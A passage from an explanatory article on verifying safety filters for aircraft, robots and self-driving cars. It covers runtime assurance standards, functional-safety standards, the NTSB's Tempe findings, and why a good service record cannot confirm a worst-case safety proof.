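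The aviation standard ASTM F3269, which lets certified components guard an uncertified function, puts most of the verification burden on the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback. It also allows several fallbacks, for example one each for terrain, other aircraft and no-fly zones. The designer must then handle dangers that arise together, such as when pulling up from the ground could lead into another aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues also describe an alternative in which a predictive filter checks the fallback by simulation during operation, so the fallback needs no advance verification. The verification burden then falls on the simulation and its model.

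A filter must also detect its own faults. Auto GCAS relies on navigation data to determine which way is up, so a failed navigation unit could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Common checks detect missing signals from components and values outside a reasonable range. A wrong value can pass both checks, as happened with the frozen sensors on the A321.

For robots, NVIDIA names IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and ISO 13849, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. Road vehicles have a corresponding standard, ISO 26262. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by integrity level. At level 3, a function that operates continuously may fail dangerously at most about once in 10 million hours. NVIDIA calls its safety island "capable" of level 3, but this describes only the component. The robot maker still has to show that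 the whole safety function, from sensor to brake, reaches the required level.

Electronics that work perfectly can still carry out a bad decision, such as when a neural network fails to recognise a kneeling worker. ISO 21448 addresses this kind of inadequate design for road vehicles. NVIDIA reports contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, an emerging standard on functional safety and AI, and to ISO 25785-1, which covers robots such as Digit that must actively keep their balance.

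The NTSB found that, at the time of the Tempe crash, federal safety standards and assessment protocols for driverless cars were lacking and developers could choose whether to submit a safety self-assessment. It recommended that regulators require these self-assessments and evaluate them, including their safeguards for monitoring the operator.

### Why a good record does not confirm a worst-case proof

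A service record covers only the disturbances that occurred, while a worst-case proof covers every disturbance within its bound. A failure in service can expose a false assumption in the proof, but successes, however many, can't show that the filter would have handled other disturbances.

Most hours of service also don't test the filter's intervention, because the planner stays well inside the safe set. For Auto GCAS, the relevant tests are the occasions when it had to act. If there had been 12 such occasions and it had succeeded every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Showing a success rate of at least 98 percent with the same confidence would take 149 recoveries without a failure. The published counts list only successes, so they can't establish such a limit on their own.

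Software updates further weaken the record as evidence. Waymo retrains its driving model with experience from the road, so its 170 million miles come from many versions of the planner, and probably of the validation layer too. A proof about the filter can still hold after the planner changes, but the crash statistics come from earlier versions, so a new version needs its own.
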